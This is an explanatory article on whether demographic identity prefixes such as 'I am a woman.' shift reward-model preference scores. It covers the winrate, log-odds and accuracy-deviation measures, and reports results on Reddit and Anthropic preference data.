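# Demographic prefixes and reward models: whether identity labels shift preference scores, and how to measure the direction of the shift

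## What is a reward model, and what does it mean to add a demographic prefix?

A reward model is a neural network that gives a piece of text a score, usually a single number, meant to predict how much people would like it. Developers use these scores to train chatbots and other language models. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. So traits that raise the score, for good reasons or bad, tend to appear in the trained model's answers.

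Identity is one possible bad reason for a score to change. A demographic prefix is a short identity statement, such as "I am a woman.", placed in front of an answer. The advice in the answer stays the same, but its score may move. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* by changing only the identity label and comparing the scores.

### How developers build a reward model

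Developers build a reward model by adding one small layer to a pretrained language model, a network that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The reward model takes a prompt and a response as input. According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the added layer usually turns the network's internal representation at the last word or word fragment of the text into one number, which is the score.

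A reward model's score means nothing until the model is trained on preference data, which are records of which of two responses to the same prompt people preferred. For InstructGPT, whose recipe most later work copied, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts at this stage and asked people to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, which yields six to 36 pairs per ranking. Other datasets get their comparisons more cheaply. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which Kumar and colleagues used, takes Reddit posts in which people ask for advice and infers from the upvotes which of two comments readers preferred. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes reward models as learning from the preferences of either people or other AI systems.

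To get from pairs to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, and that the chance of a judge preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(S(A) − S(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that a difference of zero gives even odds. Training then adjusts the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising this quantity, the loss, averaged over all pairs:

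loss = −log σ(S(chosen) − S(rejected))

Suppose someone asks how to get a rental deposit back, and people preferred a careful answer to a vague one. The reward model scores the careful answer 1.2 and the vague one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model gives the human choice a probability of σ(0.8), or about 0.69, and the loss is about 0.37. If the scores were reversed, that probability would be only 0.31 and the loss would be about 1.17. The correction would also be larger, because each training step raises the careful answer's score relative to the vague one's in proportion to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, which is 0.31 with the original scores and 0.69 with the reversed ones.

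Adding 100 to both scores would not change the difference of 0.8 or anything that follows from it, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning on its own. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, point out that each reward model has its own scale, so a gap of 0.8 in one model is not comparable to a gap of 0.8 in another. Even within one model, scores given under different prompts may not share a scale, because training only compares responses to the same prompt.

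Some reward models score two responses together. Kumar and colleagues put both responses into a single text, marked as Response 1 and Response 2, and score that text. Then they swap the two responses and score it again. If the score is higher with answer A first, they count A as the preferred response. They chose this design because it agrees with human choices more often than separate scoring does. In the prefix test, the model therefore receives the versions labelled "I am a woman." and "I am a man." in the same input, whereas a standard reward model would receive them one at a time.

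Another type, the generative reward model, has no scoring layer. A developer gives a language model two answers and written instructions for judging them, and the model writes which is better. Lambert's textbook reprints a well-known example of such instructions from the chat evaluation MT-Bench. It lists the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants as things the judge should ignore, but it doesn't list identity statements.

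### Where the scores go

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. This repeats over thousands of batches or more. Training also penalizes the policy for drifting too far from a frozen copy of the original model.

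A developer can also use the scores without training anything. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes several answers to one question, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the top one. A developer can also filter data with the scores, keeping only the examples that score well for later training. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), a study of reward models for generated images, lists these two uses alongside training and concludes that a pipeline built on the models it tested "implicitly applies a demographically skewed filter" in all three cases.

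Since InstructGPT, developers have come to rely less on reward models for mathematics and code, where they can often check the answer directly and reward the policy for being right. They still use reward models for general preferences. The final training stage of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, mixes checkable problems with reward models, and *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report of a more recent model, also describes combining verifiable rewards with human preference feedback. Reward models are left with questions that have no answer key, such as how to deal with a landlord, whether to complain to human resources, or how to save money. People are also likely to mention who they are when they ask these questions.

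### The prefix test

The test uses two copies of an answer from a preference dataset, one beginning with "I am a woman." and the other with "I am a man." The reward model scores each copy as a response to the original question, and the process is repeated for every answer in the dataset. The two prefixes form a prefix pair, and a prefix's winrate is the share of comparisons in which its copy scores higher. For race, Kumar and colleagues used "I am black.", "I am white." and "I am hispanic."

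The two copies are otherwise identical, so the quality of the answer cannot explain a consistent preference between them. Kumar and colleagues also compare each prefixed copy with a copy that has no prefix. The prefixed copy both names a group and has an extra sentence that may read oddly at the start of an answer, so if the plain copy scores higher, either could be the reason. Comparing a "woman" prefix with a "man" prefix is cleaner because both copies have an added sentence.

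Adding two different demographic prefixes to the same text produces one kind of counterfactual pair, which is two versions of a text that differ only in the group they name. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Kusner and colleagues, who in 2017 defined a model as fair to a person if its output would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. Garg and colleagues applied this definition to text in 2019 by swapping the word that names a group and checking whether a toxicity classifier's output changed. Ghazaryan and Dönmez make a subtler change than adding a prefix. They use WinoGender, a set of sentences about people in various occupations, and change only the gendered expression, such as a pronoun.

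Calling such tests "counterfactual" overstates what they show. *Bias at the End of the Score* calls the notion imperfect for attributes such as race, since nobody can say exactly what the same person of a different race would be like. The problem is milder with text, but it still limits the conclusion, because the test measures how a few words change a score, not how the model would treat the different things that different people actually write.

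### Three places to put the label

An identity label can describe the author of the answer, the person asking, or the person whose judgement the evaluator should imitate. The same rise in score means something different in each case.

Kumar and colleagues put the label at the start of the response, as in "I am a woman. Send your landlord a written demand for the deposit." The label therefore describes whoever wrote the answer. Few chatbots would open like this, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their prefixes reflect neither how users phrase things nor how developers collect preference data. The nearest natural case is probably a human answer, such as a Reddit comment whose author mentions being a woman. Kumar and colleagues defend the prefix as a diagnostic tool and argue that deployed systems do receive similar information from earlier in a conversation, a system prompt (the standing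 instructions a developer gives a chatbot), or a user profile. They are right, but these cues will mostly describe the user, not the author of the answer, so a result for labels on the response may not hold for them.

Demir and colleagues put the label in the user's message, as in "I'm a black person. How do I achieve a long term savings goal?", and compare it with the same question from a white person. This is much closer to ordinary use, because people do tell chatbots who they are, and some chatbots keep such facts in memory. But a label in the prompt sometimes ought to change the answer, so Demir and colleagues sort their pairs by whether it should. Cooking instructions should be the same for a black and a white user. A list of notable female filmmakers should differ from a list of male ones. For advice before a blind date, they accept either the same answer or different ones. So when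 a reward model scores one fixed answer differently under two prompts, the difference may be a mistake, or it may be correct because the answer fits only one of the questions.

The label can also go into an instruction that tells the evaluator whose view to take. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) placed such instructions before questions from public opinion surveys and had reward models score the possible answers. One version asks for an answer "as if the sex you were assigned at birth were female". Another gives a self-description, "I was born as a female", and a third gives a survey question about sex with the answer already filled in. A developer might use such an instruction to make a reward model judge as a particular audience would, in which case the label is supposed to change the scores.

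### A change in scores is not always a change in rankings

The two answers about the deposit scored 1.2 and 0.4. If adding "I am a woman." to the user's message raises both scores by 0.3, to 1.5 and 0.7, the ranking stays the same. Best-of-N sampling still picks the careful answer, and a training method that compares responses only within one prompt gets the same signal as before. The size of the gaps between scores also affects how strongly reinforcement learning changes the model, so Elle slightly overstates the point in saying that preference learning depends on relative rankings and that any two reward models with the same rankings will produce the same trained model. Absolute scores matter too if a data filter uses a fixed cut-off. With a cut-off of 1.3, for example, the filter would keep the careful answer when the user mentions being a woman and discard it when she doesn't.

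Labels on the responses can do more damage because the two competing answers need not carry the same label. If adding "I am a woman." to only the vague answer raises its score by 1.0, to 1.4, it outscores the careful answer, which has 1.2. The reward model then ranks the worse advice higher because of its author's claimed gender.

Kumar and colleagues therefore ask separately how far a prefix changes the preference between two copies of the same answer, and how far prefixes change the model's accuracy, meaning how often it agrees with the human ranking of two different answers. A large effect of the first kind does not imply a large effect of the second. If a label raised an answer's score by only 0.01 points, it would decide every comparison between identical copies, because nothing else separates them, but it would almost never overturn a real difference in quality. A lopsided result on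 identical text shows that the label reliably breaks ties, but finding how much it weighs against an answer's content takes another measurement.

A label can change a reward model's scores without favouring either group overall. For example, a model might raise the scores of answers labelled "woman" on legal questions and answers labelled "man" on workplace questions by equal amounts, leaving neither group ahead overall.

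## How is the preference between two prefixes measured?

Kumar and colleagues use the same method of comparing two responses to measure both which prefix wins when the answers are identical and how much prefixes change the reward model's agreement with people.

### One input, two orders

For the combined text, Kumar and colleagues use a fixed template with a question q and two responses, A and B:

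T(q, A, B) = "Prompt:" + q + "Response 1:" + A + "Response 2:" + B

If S is the reward model's score for a text, the comparison of the two orders is:

M(q, A, B) = 1 if S(T(q, A, B)) > S(T(q, B, A)), and 0 otherwise

A result of 1 is a win for A because the model learns to give a high score when the better response comes first. For each pair in the preference data used for training, the chosen text has the better response first and the rejected text has it second.

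Scoring both orders and subtracting one score from the other removes any constant preference for the first position. Suppose A's advantage over B is d, and whichever text comes first gets a bonus b. The first text's score is then d + b when A comes first and −d + b when B does. The difference is 2d, which doesn't depend on b. If A is slightly worse (d = −0.2) and the bonus is 0.5, the two scores are 0.3 and 0.7. A might seem to win from the first score alone, but the difference is −0.4, so B wins. Subtraction does not fully remove a bonus that depends on the label. If "I am a woman." gained 0.3 from coming first and "I am a man." gained only 0.1, the difference would include an extra 0.2 in favour of "woman".

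Position effects are common enough to justify the second scoring. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) listed several possible answers in a prompt and varied the position of the correct one. This changed the accuracy of all five reward models they tested. An older model built on DeBERTa was most accurate when the correct answer came last, while the other four tended to be more accurate when it came first. For one of the strongest models, the accuracy gap between first and last position was 24 percentage points on school mathematics but about 3 points or less on the other three benchmarks, so no fixed correction would have worked. This is indirect evidence about the prefix test, because the options were in the prompt rather than in two response slots.

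Kumar and colleagues mention that leaving the second slot empty gives a separate score for each response, which is what reinforcement learning needs. One could also run the prefix test this way, but the result might differ because "I am a woman." and "I am a man." would never appear in the same input.

### Winrate and winrate deviation

For the winrate, Kumar and colleagues take every distinct question and answer in a dataset, so an answer that appears in several comparisons counts once. With p₁ and p₂ as the two prefixes, they average the results over all n answers a:

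winrate w(p₁, p₂) = (1/n) × the sum of M(q, p₁ + a, p₂ + a)

winrate deviation ω(p₁, p₂) = w(p₁, p₂) − 0.5

If the "woman" copy beats the "man" copy on 900 of 1,000 answers, the winrate is 0.9 and its deviation from 0.5 is +0.4. The deviation can range from −0.5 to +0.5. Kumar and colleagues call its magnitude the "auto-influence" of the prefixes. An auto-influence of 0.4 could mean a 90% winrate for either "woman" or "man", so the direction of the preference has to be read from the signed deviation.

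Comparing "man" with "woman" instead of "woman" with "man" turns every win into a loss. The winrate becomes 0.1 and the deviation −0.4:

ω(p₂, p₁) = −ω(p₁, p₂)

Kumar and colleagues arrange the deviations in a matrix with one row and one column per prefix. Entries mirrored across the diagonal have the same magnitude but opposite signs, so one half of the matrix contains all the information. They describe the matrix as symmetric, which is true only of the magnitudes. Their gender test has three prefixes (none, "woman" and "man") and so three comparisons, and their race test has four prefixes and so six.

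A small deviation from a 50% winrate may be due to chance. With 240 independent comparisons and no real preference, the winrate would fall within about 6 percentage points of 50% in 95% of samples. With 10,000 comparisons, the margin shrinks to about 1 point.

### Ties and identical prefixes

M uses a strict inequality, so when the two scores are equal the result is 0, which counts as a win for the second prefix. A reward model that ignored identity labels would always give equal scores, so its winrate would be 0 whichever prefix came first. Kumar and colleagues say that an unbiased model's winrate should average 0.5, but under their formula this model would look as biased as possible. Counting each tie as half a win fixes this and makes the sign rule above exact.

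Exact ties are rare. Ghazaryan and Dönmez use the same strict rule for their gendered sentences and report ties in fewer than 1.2% of pairs in almost all cases. The exception is the reward model ArmoRM, which tied on 15 of 240 pairs when they compared female with male pronouns. Its published result works out at 122 wins for the female version, or 50.8%, with all 15 ties counted for the male version. Splitting the ties evenly would raise the female share by 3 points, to 54%, though with so few pairs neither figure is clearly different from 50%.

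Near-ties are a bigger problem because a winrate counts every comparison equally, even when the gap between the two scores is no bigger than the rounding error. Ghazaryan and Dönmez scored identical inputs again with a different batch size (the number of texts the computer processes at once), which slightly changes the rounding. Between 2% and 20% of the decisions on their gendered sentences changed.

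Comparing a prefix with itself always produces a tie, since both orders contain the same text. The formula then gives a winrate of 0 and a deviation of −0.5, which is an artefact. Kumar and colleagues rightly leave these cells blank. If the real deviations among three prefixes all had a magnitude of 0.1, including the three artificial cells would raise the average magnitude over the full matrix to 0.23.

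### Winrate, log-odds and the mean gap

Ghazaryan and Dönmez report direction as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses:

log-odds = ln(w / (1 − w))

A value of zero means no preference, and the sign always matches that of the winrate deviation. The two measures give the same information on different scales.

| Winrate of the first prefix | Winrate deviation | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
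| 25% | −0.25 | −1.10 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | +0.25 | +1.10 |
| 90% | +0.40 | +2.20 |
| 99% | +0.49 | +4.60 |

Log-odds magnify differences between winrates near 0% or 100%. A rise from 90% to 99% adds 0.09 to the deviation but 2.4 to the log-odds. At 100% the formula would divide by zero, so Ghazaryan and Dönmez clip winrates to just short of 0 and 1. The log-odds for a unanimous result then depend on the limit the analyst chooses. A cap of 99% gives 4.6, and a cap of 99.9% gives 6.9.

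Unlike the other two measures, the mean score gap shows how much a prefix wins by. It is the average difference between the scores of the two copies, which Ghazaryan and Dönmez call the mean margin. For Kumar and colleagues' template, the equivalent is the difference between the scores of the two orders.

The mean gap and the winrate can disagree about direction. Suppose the "woman" copy outscores the "man" copy by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 on three answers, and trails by 0.9 on a fourth. "Woman" wins three comparisons out of four, so its winrate is 75%, its deviation is +0.25 and its log-odds are +1.10. But the mean gap is

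(0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.9) / 4 = −0.075

which favours "man".

Which measure matters more depends on how a developer uses the scores. Best-of-N sampling between the two copies of each answer would pick "woman" three times out of four, regardless of the size of the gaps. In reinforcement learning, a policy that had to use one label everywhere would receive 0.075 more reward on average with "man". A policy that could choose a label for each question would receive an even higher average reward by using "woman" on the first three and "man" on the fourth.

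The effect of a reward gap on training also depends on the algorithm. Demir and colleagues use GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares a group of responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a group contained only the two copies, gaps of 0.1 and 0.9 would produce practically the same training signal. In a larger group, the signal depends on the size of the gap relative to the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

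No single number covers all these cases, so it makes sense to report several. In their test of labels in the user's message, Demir and colleagues report the mean gap, the mean absolute gap and the share of comparisons that each label wins. In the four-answer example, the mean absolute gap is 0.375, five times the mean gap, because large shifts in opposite directions partly cancel in the mean.

Each reward model has its own scale, so raw score gaps are useful only within one model. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez averaged the absolute gap between female and male versions over occupations, they got 26.975 for Eurus-RM-7B and 0.002 for ArmoRM. They attribute this more than 13,000-fold difference to the models' scales. The winrate and log-odds avoid the problem because they depend only on which score is higher. Another option would be to divide the prefix gap by the model's typical gap between a preferred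 and a rejected answer, which would show how large the label's effect is compared with that of answer quality.

### Accuracy deviation

Kumar and colleagues get at that question by putting prefixes on two different answers, one that people preferred (A) and one that they rejected (B). Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model still ranks A higher. With N pairs in the dataset:

accuracy acc(p₁, p₂) = (1/N) × the sum of M(q, p₁ + A, p₂ + B)

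accuracy deviation α(p₁, p₂) = acc(p₁, p₂) − acc(none, none)

"Cross-influence" is the size of the change in accuracy when the first prefix is added to the preferred answers and the second to the rejected ones. If accuracy is 80% without prefixes and 70% with "man" on the preferred answers and "woman" on the rejected ones, the change is −10 percentage points. An increase is as concerning as a decrease, because a model that becomes more accurate when the preferred answers have the prefix "woman" is still relying on the label.

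Both halves of this matrix must be measured, because putting "woman" on the preferred answers and "man" on the rejected ones is a different experiment from the reverse, and neither result can be calculated from the other. The diagonal cells, where two different answers have the same prefix, show whether the added sentence disturbs the ranking. Only the cell with no prefix on either answer is zero by definition.

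### How large a shift has to be to reverse a ranking

A simple model helps to connect the two deviations. It is only an illustration, and real reward models are messier. Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus a fixed shift for its label:

score = quality + label shift

If only the worse answer has a label, the ranking reverses when the shift is larger than the difference in quality. If both have labels, the difference between the two shifts matters instead.

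In a hypothetical set of ten answer pairs, the preferred answer's reward score minus the rejected answer's is 2.0, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.5. The reward model gets the two pairs with negative differences wrong, so its accuracy is 80%. The table shows what happens when a label adds a fixed amount to the scores of the answers that have it.

| Label shift | Winrate of labelled copy over plain copy | Accuracy with label on preferred answers | Accuracy with label on rejected answers |
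|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 90% | 60% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 30% |

The winrate is 100% in every row, although the label does nothing to the rankings in the first and wrecks them in the last.

The table also shows why the two halves of an accuracy matrix tend to differ in size. A label on the preferred answers can only correct mistakes, and a fairly accurate model makes few of them, while a label on the rejected answers can spoil any correct ranking with a small enough lead. A shift of the same size for every answer could therefore produce the imbalance that Kumar and colleagues found in a reward model trained on legal advice, where adding "I am a woman." to only the preferred answers raised accuracy by 9 points and adding it to only the rejected answers lowered accuracy by 18.

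A constant shift would make every winrate 0% or 100%, apart from ties and rounding, so a winrate of 70% means that the label's effect depends on the answer. When the effect varies, a prefix might correct five rankings and spoil five others, leaving an accuracy deviation of zero despite ten changed decisions. Kumar and colleagues take a deviation near zero as a sign of robustness, but counting the changed decisions would be a stricter check.

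### What the empty prefix leaves unclear

The extra sentence makes the result ambiguous even when the labelled copy scores higher. If an answer scores higher with "I am a woman." than with no prefix, the difference may reflect a preference for women or for answers that open with something personal.

Openings unrelated to identity can move scores a great deal. Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is ..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ...". When they put the hedge on the correct answer and left the wrong answer direct, the accuracy of the five reward models fell by an average of 22.6 points. Unlike an empty opening, though, a hedge tells the reader something about the answer. *reWordBench* (2025), a benchmark that paraphrases and otherwise alters the inputs to reward models, also shows substantial losses of accuracy across models.

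Kumar and colleagues' results suggest that the extra sentence affects the score. Reward models trained on Reddit comments tended to score the labelled copies higher than the plain one, while those trained on machine-written responses tended to score them lower. Kumar and colleagues explain the second result by saying that human-sounding prefixes look unnatural on machine-written text. The same idea could explain the Reddit result, since people on Reddit often introduce themselves before giving advice.

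A neutral control such as "I am a person." would separate the two effects. Comparing it with no prefix shows what an added sentence does, and comparing "I am a woman." with it shows what naming the group adds. If the reward model scores each copy separately, the gaps add up exactly:

(woman − none) = (woman − person) + (person − none)

If "woman" scores 0.5 above the plain copy on average and "person" scores 0.4 above it, naming the group accounts for only 0.1. Winrates can't be subtracted this way, and neither can score gaps from Kumar and colleagues' template, where each score depends on both copies. Their test could still compare "woman" and "man" directly with "person", but neither of their prefix lists includes a neutral reference like this. Without one, a win for "woman" over "man" doesn't show whether the model is rewarding one label or penalizing the other.

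Researchers who study personas in chat models already use controls of this kind. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) told chat models to answer exam questions as a man, a woman or a member of another group. They also tested the neutral personas "person", "human" and "AI", and a version with no persona. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) compared 162 personas with 30 ways of saying "helpful assistant", assuming that any differences among the 30 came from wording alone. The results for these controls stayed close to those with no persona, while the other personas varied more. A prefix test could likewise use several neutral sentences and several ways of naming each group, then check whether the differences between groups are larger than the differences between wordings.

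The control sentence also needs care. "I am a person." is an odd way for a chatbot to start an answer, and it claims that the author is human. Ghazaryan and Dönmez had a similar problem with gender-neutral pronouns. Replacing "she" with "they" also changed "was" to "were" in 34 of their 240 pairs, and ArmoRM chose the neutral version in 71% of those pairs, compared with 50% of the rest. Comparisons between groups can also include unintended differences. Kumar and colleagues write "I am hispanic." without the capital letter, so a reward model that penalizes careless spelling might give that prefix a lower score for a reason unrelated to ethnicity.

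The accuracy deviation has the same weakness because its baseline is accuracy with no prefixes. Subtracting acc(man, woman) from acc(woman, man) removes that baseline and leaves a comparison in which every answer has an added sentence. The diagonal, where both answers have the same label, gives another check. In Kumar and colleagues' legal-advice model, accuracy on the diagonal for gender differed from the baseline by less than half a point, so adding a sentence to both answers did little harm. This check doesn't measure the effect of adding a sentence to only one answer, as every comparison with the empty prefix does.

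## Which prefixes did trained reward models favour?

The favoured prefixes depended on the training data. When Kumar and colleagues trained reward models on Reddit comments, an answer usually scored higher with an identity statement in front of it, and "I am a woman." and "I am black." raised scores most. When they trained on conversations with Anthropic's chatbots, answers tended to score best with no identity statement, though in the race test "I am white." scored about as well as no statement and higher than "I am black."

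### Reddit comments and chatbot responses

The Reddit data, from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, contain 385,000 comparisons between comments that people wrote in 18 forums and other users ranked by voting. Early comments collect more votes because more people see them, so the dataset includes only pairs in which the later comment scored higher. The votes are still an imperfect record of readers' opinions, because users can see a comment's score and tend to upvote comments that already have many votes.

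Kumar and colleagues trained separate reward models on four of these forums: legaladvice (23,287 comparisons), askacademia (35,253), explainlikeimfive (21,676), where people ask for simple explanations, and askhr (9,331), where they ask about human resources. Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from Western, English-speaking countries. If they mostly upvoted people like themselves, one would expect the reward models to favour "man" over "woman".

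*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the other dataset. Language models, nearly all with 52 billion parameters, wrote the responses. Crowdworkers in the United States chatted with a model, saw two possible responses at each turn and picked one. For the helpfulness part (about 118,000 comparisons), they asked for help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness part (about 44,000), they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, so the response they didn't pick counts as better. Around 20 workers supplied about 80% of the data, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time.

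The "better" response in the harmlessness part is often not a good one. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read a sample of these responses and judged only 11.8% acceptable, meaning the model refused or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed to give a sensible answer, and the remaining 43.7% were harmful but less so than the alternative.

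Kumar and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's full dataset and, separately, on the harmlessness part. They started from seven pretrained models, ranging from opt-350m (350 million parameters) to Llama 2 13B (13 billion). They trained each reward model for one pass through its data, then tested it on the same dataset with the gender and race prefixes.

### Gender labels on legal advice

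The most detailed results are for a Llama 2 7B reward model trained on the legaladvice forum. Without prefixes, its preferences matched those of Reddit's voters on 79.05% of comparisons, close to the best published result of about 81%. The table shows how often the first prefix scored higher than the second on identical answers, then how many percentage points accuracy changed when the two prefixes were on different answers.

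| First prefix | Second prefix | Winrate of first | Accuracy change, first on better answer and second on worse | Accuracy change, second on better answer and first on worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| woman | none | 98.8% | +8.95 | −17.96 |
| man | none | 93.0% | +1.62 | −3.66 |
| woman | man | 90.5% | +5.81 | −9.16 |

The prefixes "I am a woman." and "I am a man." both almost always raised an answer's score, so they had similar winrates against no prefix. But "I am a woman." must have raised scores by much more, because adding it to only the worse answers cut accuracy by 18 points, to 61%, while adding "I am a man." to only the worse answers cut accuracy by less than 4 points.

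In the last row, both answers have a prefix, so neither has an extra sentence that the other lacks. Accuracy was 84.9% when the better answers had the "woman" prefix and the worse ones had the "man" prefix, and 69.9% when the prefixes were swapped. Changing which commenter claimed to be a woman therefore shifted accuracy by 15 points, although the legal advice was the same in both tests.

### Race labels on legal advice

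The same base model and forum gave these results for race:

| First prefix | Second prefix | Winrate of first | Accuracy change, first on better answer and second on worse | Accuracy change, second on better answer and first on worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black | none | 99.4% | +7.96 | −15.18 |
| Hispanic | none | 94.7% | +7.33 | −11.62 |
| white | none | 90.6% | +0.84 | −4.71 |
| black | Hispanic | 81.9% | −1.68 | −1.94 |
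| black | white | 79.4% | +7.17 | −10.21 |
| Hispanic | white | 73.4% | +7.28 | −9.21 |

"Black" won all three of its comparisons, followed by "Hispanic", "white" and no prefix. When both answers had the same race label, accuracy stayed within half a point of the baseline.

Winrates are a poor guide to how much the labels affect accuracy. "Black" beat "Hispanic" on 82% of identical answers, yet swapping the two labels between competing answers barely changed accuracy, which was 77.4% one way and 77.1% the other. "Hispanic" beat "white" less often, on 73% of identical answers, but swapping those labels changed accuracy by 16.5 points. The most likely explanation is that "black" had a small, steady advantage over "Hispanic", while both had a larger but less predictable advantage over "white".

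The two tables also help to separate the effect of naming a group from that of adding a sentence. Putting a label on only the worse answer led to a drop of 18.0 points for "woman", 15.2 for "black", 11.6 for "Hispanic", 4.7 for "white" and 3.7 for "man". Most of the drop seems to come from the particular group named, because if it came mainly from the extra sentence, the drops would have been about the same size for every label. The model might instead add a large bonus for any personal opening and remove most of it for "man" and "white", but that would still be a difference between groups.

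### Did the base model matter?

All seven base models ended up with strong preferences between prefixes on legaladvice. The averages below measure the size of these preferences, regardless of direction.

| Base model | Accuracy without prefixes | Gender: average winrate deviation | Gender: average accuracy change (points) | Race: average winrate deviation | Race: average accuracy change (points) |
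|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| opt-350m | 70.55% | 0.439 | 4.2 | 0.322 | 2.4 |
| Flan-T5-large | 79.48% | 0.479 | 11.0 | 0.484 | 12.3 |
| GPT-J 6B | 79.45% | 0.417 | 13.9 | 0.380 | 12.5 |
| Falcon 7B | 79.35% | 0.364 | 6.2 | 0.333 | 6.9 |
| Llama 7B | 79.11% | 0.454 | 9.6 | 0.409 | 11.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 79.06% | 0.441 | 5.3 | 0.366 | 5.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 81.88% | 0.374 | 5.8 | 0.335 | 7.7 |

Only opt-350m had smaller average accuracy changes than Llama 2 7B, the model with the 18-point drop. GPT-J's were more than twice as large as Llama 2 7B's. Kumar and colleagues don't publish GPT-J's full matrix, but its largest drop was probably more than 18 points.

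Five of the models had almost the same accuracy, between 79.06% and 79.48%, but their average accuracy change for gender ranged from 5.3 to 13.9 points, so a developer who compared only accuracy would miss this difference.

With only one larger model and no repeated training runs, the study leaves open whether larger models resist prefixes better. Kumar and colleagues suggest that they do, pointing to Llama 2 13B, but the table gives little support for this. Compared with Llama 2 7B, the larger model has smaller winrate deviations, but its accuracy changes are slightly larger for gender and clearly larger for race. In their summary across all the datasets, they report the reverse, that Llama 2 13B had higher winrate deviations and lower accuracy changes.

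Kumar and colleagues also attribute opt-350m's small accuracy changes to its low accuracy. Low accuracy doesn't fully explain them, because a weak model could just as well have small gaps between its scores, which would make its rankings easier to reverse. The labels must have shifted opt-350m's scores in a consistent direction, but only slightly compared with the gaps between answers. Because opt-350m also did badly on the other datasets, Kumar and colleagues excluded it from their analysis of direction, so those results come from the other six models.

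### An accuracy below chance

The lowest accuracy mentioned is for askhr, the human-resources forum. The Llama 2 7B reward model agreed with voters on only 47.08% of comparisons there when the better answers began with "I am a man." and the worse ones with "I am a woman." Earlier work had reached 70% to 80% accuracy on the four forums without prefixes.

The model may not really have been worse than a coin toss, since the askhr test set has only 395 comparisons and the margin of error would be about 5 points either way. But it had lost nearly all its ability to tell good advice from bad, while the same arrangement of labels had left accuracy at 70% on legaladvice. The result is more striking because prefixes seemed to have a smaller effect on askhr overall than on the other forums.

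### Direction by dataset

| Training data | Gender, from most to least favoured | Race, from most to least favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Four Reddit forums | woman, man, none | black, Hispanic, white, none |
| Anthropic | none, woman, man | none and white about equal, Hispanic, black |

On the Reddit data, "woman" beat both "man" and no prefix in all six models and all four forums. The race order generally held, with exceptions. Kumar and colleagues call these results striking because most documented biases favour men and white people. The gender result also contradicts the guess that Reddit's mostly male voters would have taught the models to favour men.

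On Anthropic's data, no single prefix came first for all six models in the gender test. "Woman" was level with "man" or slightly ahead. The race results were noisier, but "white" had a high winrate over "black".

The most obvious difference between the datasets is the position of the empty prefix, but comparing the labels with each other is more informative about the groups themselves. "Woman" did at least as well as "man" on both datasets, while "black" ranked ahead of "white" on Reddit and behind it on Anthropic's data. So the experiments don't support a general claim that reward models favour one racial group, and the evidence that they favour "woman" over "man" is strong only for the Reddit data.

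Bai and colleagues had already tested their own reward models, trained on the Anthropic data, for gender bias. They scored sentences such as "The CEO was a lady", using 76 occupations and 12 matched pairs of gendered words. Replacing a word with its opposite-gender counterpart, such as "mother" with "father", changed the score no more than replacing it with another word for the same gender, such as "gentleman" with "boyfriend". They concluded that the models had no substantial bias. This fits the small gap that Kumar and colleagues found between "woman" and "man", but the test could easily miss such a gap. If scores vary a lot from word to word, that variation can hide a small advantage for one gender, even a perfectly consistent one.

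On the full Anthropic dataset, prefixes changed accuracy by about 10% on average, as much as in some of the more affected legaladvice models. Kumar and colleagues had expected a smaller effect because the responses are machine-written. The effect was much weaker in models trained only on the harmlessness part of the dataset.

### Do identity statements look unnatural on machine-written answers?

Kumar and colleagues give this as the reason answers in the Anthropic data scored best without a prefix. The explanation is plausible, and the way Anthropic collected its data suggests a more specific version, in which a prefix like "I am a woman." lowers the score because it is false when a chatbot says it. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only honest answers.

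People do sometimes reject such statements. *HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) gives an example from another dataset, in which a user asked two chatbots how old they were and preferred the one that said it was an AI without a physical form to the one that claimed to be 30. But crowdworkers didn't reliably filter out dishonest responses. Bai and colleagues mention that their crowdworkers often chose responses with broken web links.

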